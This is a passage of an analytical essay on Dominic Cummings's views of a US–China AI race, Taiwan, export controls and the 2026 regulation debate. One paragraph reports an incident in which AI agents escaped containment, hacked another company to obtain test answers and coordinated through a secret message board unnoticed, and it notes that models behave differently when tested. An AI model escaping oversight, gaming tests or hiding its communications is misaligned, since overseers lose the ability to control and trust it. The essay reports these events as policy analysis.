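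His stronger argument is about credibility. He accepts that nuclear deterrence worked in Europe, because NATO had a mutual defence agreement and Moscow could believe that America would honour it. But he doesn't think China believes that America regards Taiwan as a matter of survival. He may be right as far as the island's history goes, but his argument is weaker for its chip factories, which matter far more to America than they did when the old policy took shape. He also leaves out what the Taiwanese want, though they govern themselves and it isn't obvious that a plan to keep the peace should give their wishes so little weight.

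### The Manhattan Project

Supporters of an AGI race often call for a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI. Cummings has studied the original for years and thinks politicians misunderstand it.

In his 2019 post, Cummings disputed an analyst's estimate of the most America would spend on an AI experiment. The analyst had used the Manhattan Project's share of the economy, about 1% of GDP, which came to some $200 billion. Cummings objected that the project was limited by theory, engineering and scarce materials, never by money. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, took extraordinary steps to keep funds flowing and would have got more if he had needed it. Cummings preferred to use the defence budget at the height of the Cold War, which would make the ceiling at least five to eight times higher, or $1 trillion to $1.6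 trillion. This was a sensible correction, and five years later Aschenbrenner was writing about trillion-dollar computing clusters for training models.

Cummings also drew a lesson about management from the Manhattan Project, in which the famous physicists at Los Alamos were a fairly small part of an engineering operation spread across America. By his account, the Pentagon pushed Groves out, the ballistic missile programme had to relearn his methods a decade later, and NASA forgot them again after the moon landings. But China built on the work of Qian Xuesen, the Caltech-trained engineer behind its missile and space programmes, and made officials at the Central Party School study systems engineering. Cummings concluded in Oxford that the America of Groves "doesn't exist anymore", because people like Groves now run companies such as SpaceX.

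His warning about war can still hold even if America can no longer carry out such a project. That inability alone would give China less to fear, but the companies have pushed AI forward without a General Groves in government, so America could gain a large lead while its state remained too weak to protect that lead or use it in negotiations. This combination is more dangerous than a competent Manhattan Project, and it fits Cummings's view of Whitehall as well as Washington.

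### The Soviet bioweapons programme

In *Snippets 10* Cummings uses a Cold War example to warn about agreements. The West congratulated itself on a treaty banning biological weapons, while the Soviet Union built a huge secret programme that, he says, went undetected until after 1991. He is right that the Soviets cheated, but the programme was detected earlier than he says. Washington voiced suspicions after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. But he defected 14 years after the treaty took effect, and relying on defectors is a poor way to check compliance.

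The example somewhat weakens Cummings's case for an accommodation with China. If great powers cheat on weapons treaties, China might sign an agreement on AI and carry on in secret, and so might America. It weakens his advice on Taiwan less, because Washington could go back to its old language without trusting Beijing, and each side could see whether the other kept to it. But a calmer Taiwan Strait would not end the AI race, and to slow it the two countries would still need some way to check on each other.

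Checking may be easier for AI than it was for biological weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the largest cluster to need 100 gigawatts of electricity, too much to hide in a laboratory. This advantage would shrink if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on much less hardware. Cummings hasn't worked through any of this in his open writing, and his case for accommodation is incomplete without it.

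### Sabotage, winning and time

Like Cummings, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that rivals won't stand by while one country builds a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters the others from pursuing destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, for example with cyberattacks. They compare it with nuclear deterrence and deny that they are calling for attacks. They argue that a stable version could discourage reckless projects without a war.

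Cummings's history gives reasons to doubt that deterrence based on sabotaging rivals' AI projects would stay stable. Everyone recognises a missile launch, but governments could argue for months about whether a training run justified sabotage. A company whose system failed might not know whether it had been attacked or had made a mistake. If Cummings is right about how leaders behave in a crisis, they would make these judgements badly and in a hurry. A fair reply is that the ability to sabotage exists anyway, so it is better to agree on rules for it.

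In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of a race what America would really do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while China caught up. He argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany had no serious bomb project. They built the bomb anyway and made certain that the Soviet Union would want one.

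Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer China the deal, but that only works if China accepts. If Cummings is right that it would refuse, America must either attack or lose its lead, and supporters of the plan should say which they would choose.

The best argument for a lead is that it gives America time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wants a big enough lead to stop for six months during rapid progress, or to move a large share of computing power to alignment. America could do this with a two-year lead, but probably not with a two-month one. Cummings has no good reply, because friendlier relations with Beijing would not by themselves give researchers more time.

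Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race uses up the time it is supposed to gain, because a country that puts speed first will keep finding reasons not to stop. They set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races, each scores 3; if both race, each scores 2; if only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Only the order of the scores matters. Each country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

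The two philosophers think this understates the dangers to the winner. They would race, if at all, only against an opponent who was certain to race, and they doubt that any opponent is. Cummings's warning supports their view. If China would respond with sabotage or war to the United States racing alone, the 4 in the table should be less than 3, and each country does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to. It is hard to give each side grounds for that expectation, because the other could cheat.

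### Chips and American policy in 2026

American officials talk about an AI race, but their actions have been less consistent. The government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win", yet in December 2025 Donald Trump announced that he would license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* defended it on the ground that AI progress had plateaued. That defence no longer holds after the advances of 2026.

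Congress was trying to tighten export controls while another branch of the American government loosened them. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export control bills, and the Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips stayed where they were allowed to be. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls alone would largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling. The split between the branches is very different from Aschenbrenner's disciplined plan and from the confident superpower that Cummings imagined lecturing the Chinese. It is closer to Cummings's other fear, that rivals must guess what a confused government intends.

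Cummings doesn't mention American export controls in *On the referendum #31*, *Snippets 10* or the Oxford conversation. He discusses chips as something Britain should buy and as a reason Taiwan is dangerous. The omission matters for his argument about war. The controls may slow China down, but a China that can't buy the best Taiwanese chips also has less to lose if fighting wrecks the factories.

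His central prediction, about how Beijing would react, remains untested. By early December 2026 China had not invaded Taiwan or openly attacked an American AI lab, but no American president had yet announced a machine that would make the Chinese armed forces irrelevant. The best evidence he offers of Chinese ambition is a 2017 government plan, which he says aimed to catch up with America in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030.

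## How his views compare with AI-safety and accelerationist positions

Cummings fears AI and opposes a race with China, but he does not fully side with the campaigners who want to stop AI. *AI and power* gives a "Hollywood pitch summary" of his views as of October 2026. He thinks the destruction will be greater than the optimists expect, and that attempts by the old regimes to regulate AI will "probably generally do more harm than good". He also hopes AI speeds up regime change, because he believes the old regimes are driving people towards violence and war. His fourth point is about the politics of the "stop" people, but most of it is behind the paywall.

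Cummings calls his views "highly incoherent" and says he sympathises with people who are very hostile to each other. He had already shown this in 2023, when the accounts he recommended in *Snippets 10* included those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI built as quickly as possible. His first three points don't contradict one another, since AI could be very dangerous and governments could still make the danger worse. But together they leave him with few ways to reduce it.

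### Stopping AI or slowing it down

Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that if anyone built a superhuman AI in anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and wanted states to be willing to bomb any data centre that broke the ban. The campaign group ControlAI also wants governments to ban superintelligence.

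*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for ControlAI, argues that companies can't rely on testing to catch dangerous systems before release. A company has to run an AI agent to test it, so an agent that can break out may do harm during the test. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none. Bilge's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test. The agents had coordinated through a secret message board that OpenAI did not notice for months.

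Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew a milder conclusion from the same incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

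Before Cummings asked for help with this, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated 28 July 2026.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law in November. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and control the overall pace of progress. According to the summary in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or releases.

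Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He and Yudkowsky disagree most about the last reason. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a 90-day wait will hardly help. Amodei has dismissed the idea that such a system would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, calling it a "hidden assumption". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that pessimists had argued carefully for that conclusion.

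### The accelerationists and "regulatory capture"

Andreessen thinks both camps fear the wrong thing. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argued that AI has no desires and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He wanted big companies to build it "as fast and aggressively as they can", but not to obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war.

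David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump and formerly his "AI czar", makes a similar case. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in September 2026 (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher that set off the new calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When the heads of the leading labs asked for limits again around the start of December, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, usually against newcomers (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

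The suspicion is reasonable. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Dave Karpf is suspicious too, although he wants more regulation. He points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and concludes that people should stop trusting Amodei with so much power. But Sam Altman of OpenAI also welcomed the September plan, which is odd if it mainly protects Anthropic, though a slower leader would suit a company trying to catch up. Yudkowsky has no AI model to sell, and a company can profit from a warning that is true.

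Sacks wants some discipline for the labs. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he prefers product liability to a system of approvals, and that he told the labs to slow down by themselves and ask for nothing in return. The European Union has also chosen liability, with strict rules that start on 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works badly for the largest harms. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and most companies could not pay for the damage from the attack on the internet that Amodei imagines, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

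| | How great is the danger? | Can existing governments regulate AI? | Slow or stop? | Who should have power over it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Human extinction | They must, with a ban | Stop superintelligence | Nobody should have superintelligence; states enforce the ban |
| Pace | Serious, but care can make it small | Yes, with evaluators inside the labs | Slow down | Companies, under democratic laws |
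| Accelerate | Overstated | Approval rules mostly help big companies | No compulsory slowdown | Competing companies, answerable to courts |
| Cummings | Greater than optimists think | Probably not | No clear answer in his open posts | A new regime run by abler people |

Cummings sounds like a safety advocate on the danger of AI and like an accelerationist on regulation, but his reasons for distrusting regulation differ from Andreessen's. Andreessen worries that clever companies will use the state, while Cummings worries mainly that the state is stupid and wants it to be small but powerful. *The rage of Dominic Cummings* (Merrick, 2025) quotes his formula of "much more Hayek" (the free-market economist) for 95–99% of the economy and much more Lee Kuan Yew for the rest. He has not said in his openly available writing whether AI belongs in that remaining 1–5%.

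He has also said little about slowing down. In 2023 he told readers to remember that an open society has limited control over general technologies such as electricity and AI. He opens *AI and power* with a line from the mathematician John von Neumann, "For progress there is no cure." Both suggest that he doubts a ban would work, but we can't infer from them what he thinks of a 90-day wait.

### Three failures of regulation

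In *Snippets 10*, Cummings predicts that AI rules will block good work and miss the real dangers. He bases this on the precedents of gain-of-function research, rapid covid tests and GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Gain-of-function research is an odd example for an opponent of regulation. The American government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new review process that covered very few projects. The rules applied mainly to federally funded work, so a privately funded laboratory could largely ignore them. If this was a disaster, as Cummings says, the obvious lesson is that the rules were too weak. He also exaggerated when he told his Oxford audience, in a conversation published by City Journal, that governments had simply carried on after covid. The White House had issued a stricter policy six months earlier, in May 2024, and Trump ordered a halt to funding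 for dangerous work the following May. Still, the White House took four years to tighten the rules, which is a long time for a problem that Cummings considers simple.

Cummings complains that regulators were too strict about covid tests. The Centers for Disease Control sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, while the Food and Drug Administration's rules kept many laboratories from using their own. The FDA did not authorise an over-the-counter rapid test for use entirely at home until December. Cummings is right about the American regulators, but Britain behaved differently. The British government was testing the people of Liverpool with rapid tests in November 2020, and in June 2021 the FDA told Americans to throw away a brand of test that Britain was giving out free. Two of the regimes that Cummings calls old therefore reached opposite decisions about the same test. The British medicines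 regulator was also the first in the West to authorise the Pfizer vaccine. Cummings could answer that Britain moved quickly only because a few people forced it to, but then the result depends on who is in charge and how much authority they have.

The EU's data law, GDPR, is his best example. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and new launches fell by half. This is a large loss, though it has to be weighed against any gains in privacy. Cummings's joke that Brussels planned to "regulate Bayes Theorem" also had a basis, since the EU's 2021 draft AI law listed Bayesian estimation among the techniques that made software count as AI. Legislators dropped the list from the final text.

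The three examples fit his forecast better together than separately, because regulators blocked useful tests and apps while risky virus research went on. But he picked only failures, which are good evidence that regulators make serious mistakes. To show that regulators usually do more harm than good, he would also have to count successes, such as airline safety, and compare the results with what would have happened without any regulation.

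The history Cummings himself cites supports the case for better institutions. In Oxford he praised the Whitehall of the 1790s, where ministers promoted young talent and moved extremely fast, and where people went to jail for corruption in procurement. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a modest version of what Cummings wanted for Britain. It wants Congress to give the federal centre that tests AI models at least $84 million a year, about eight times what the centre was due to receive in 2026.

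Cummings's best reply would be that there isn't time. Amodei (2026) partly agrees. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares legislators to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a British government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and even which risks they should cover. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" in Washington.

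The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful and thinks the American government could already require companies to slow down with little setup time. That is probably right, since the government showed it can act fast when it forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June. It is much less clear whether officials can tell a dangerous training run from a safe one. Cummings's pessimism is therefore more convincing about rules that require officials to approve individual models, because officials need much less expertise to make companies report accidents or admit outside evaluators.

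### Trusting the companies instead

Safety advocates can reply that an unregulated world also depends on fallible institutions, namely the companies. Bilge recalls that in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence, then disbanded the team within a year. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI had just said that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models, and under its own rules it should halt development if it builds a model that has them.

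OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, which is roughly what Sacks asks of the labs. But the company wrote the rules, judged its own case and decided how long to wait. VandeHei and Allen conclude that AI builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. Sacks's advice also has a practical problem. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

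Cummings's own views make it hard for him to argue for trusting the AI companies to manage the risk. He assumes that hostile states quickly see the companies' ideas, and he complained in 2023 that the heads of the labs had mostly not told officials what they really thought. He does think that the companies employ much better people than Whitehall does. That is a reason to let them do the technical work, but not to let them decide alone how much risk everyone else should bear.

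### Does he want disorder?

In the New Statesman, Merrick asks whether Cummings is a Cassandra whom nobody believes or "a cheerleader, waiting to benefit from the coming disorder". He writes that Cummings wants regime change, however "painful and divisive", once called Brexit an "icebreaker of the revolution", and has been meeting Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. He adds that others have noted "a strange kind of neo-Leninism" in Cummings.

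In *AI and power*, Cummings gives nearly the opposite reason. He wants the old regimes gone because he thinks they are leading their countries into violence and war, so he sees regime change as the way to avoid the worst disorder. His practical programme is also fairly modest. Nicholas Harris (2025), who covered Cummings's Oxford lecture of June 2025 for the same magazine, called it "remarkably precise, but limited". Cummings wanted to shut the Cabinet Office and put science and technology inside the prime minister's office, and neither change requires disorder.

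Merrick's evidence shows that Cummings wants a political revolution of some kind and might gain from one, but not that he wants people to fight in the streets. A more serious problem is that his hope might not come true even if his motives are good. He often compares the present with the 1840s, and Merrick quotes him on 1848, when "dominoes fall, regimes fall, new countries are created". But most of the old rulers were back in control within about two years, and the new countries, Italy and Germany, came later and through wars. If AI is as destructive as Cummings expects, it would be terrible to have no working government in the years between the fall of one regime and the arrival of a better one.
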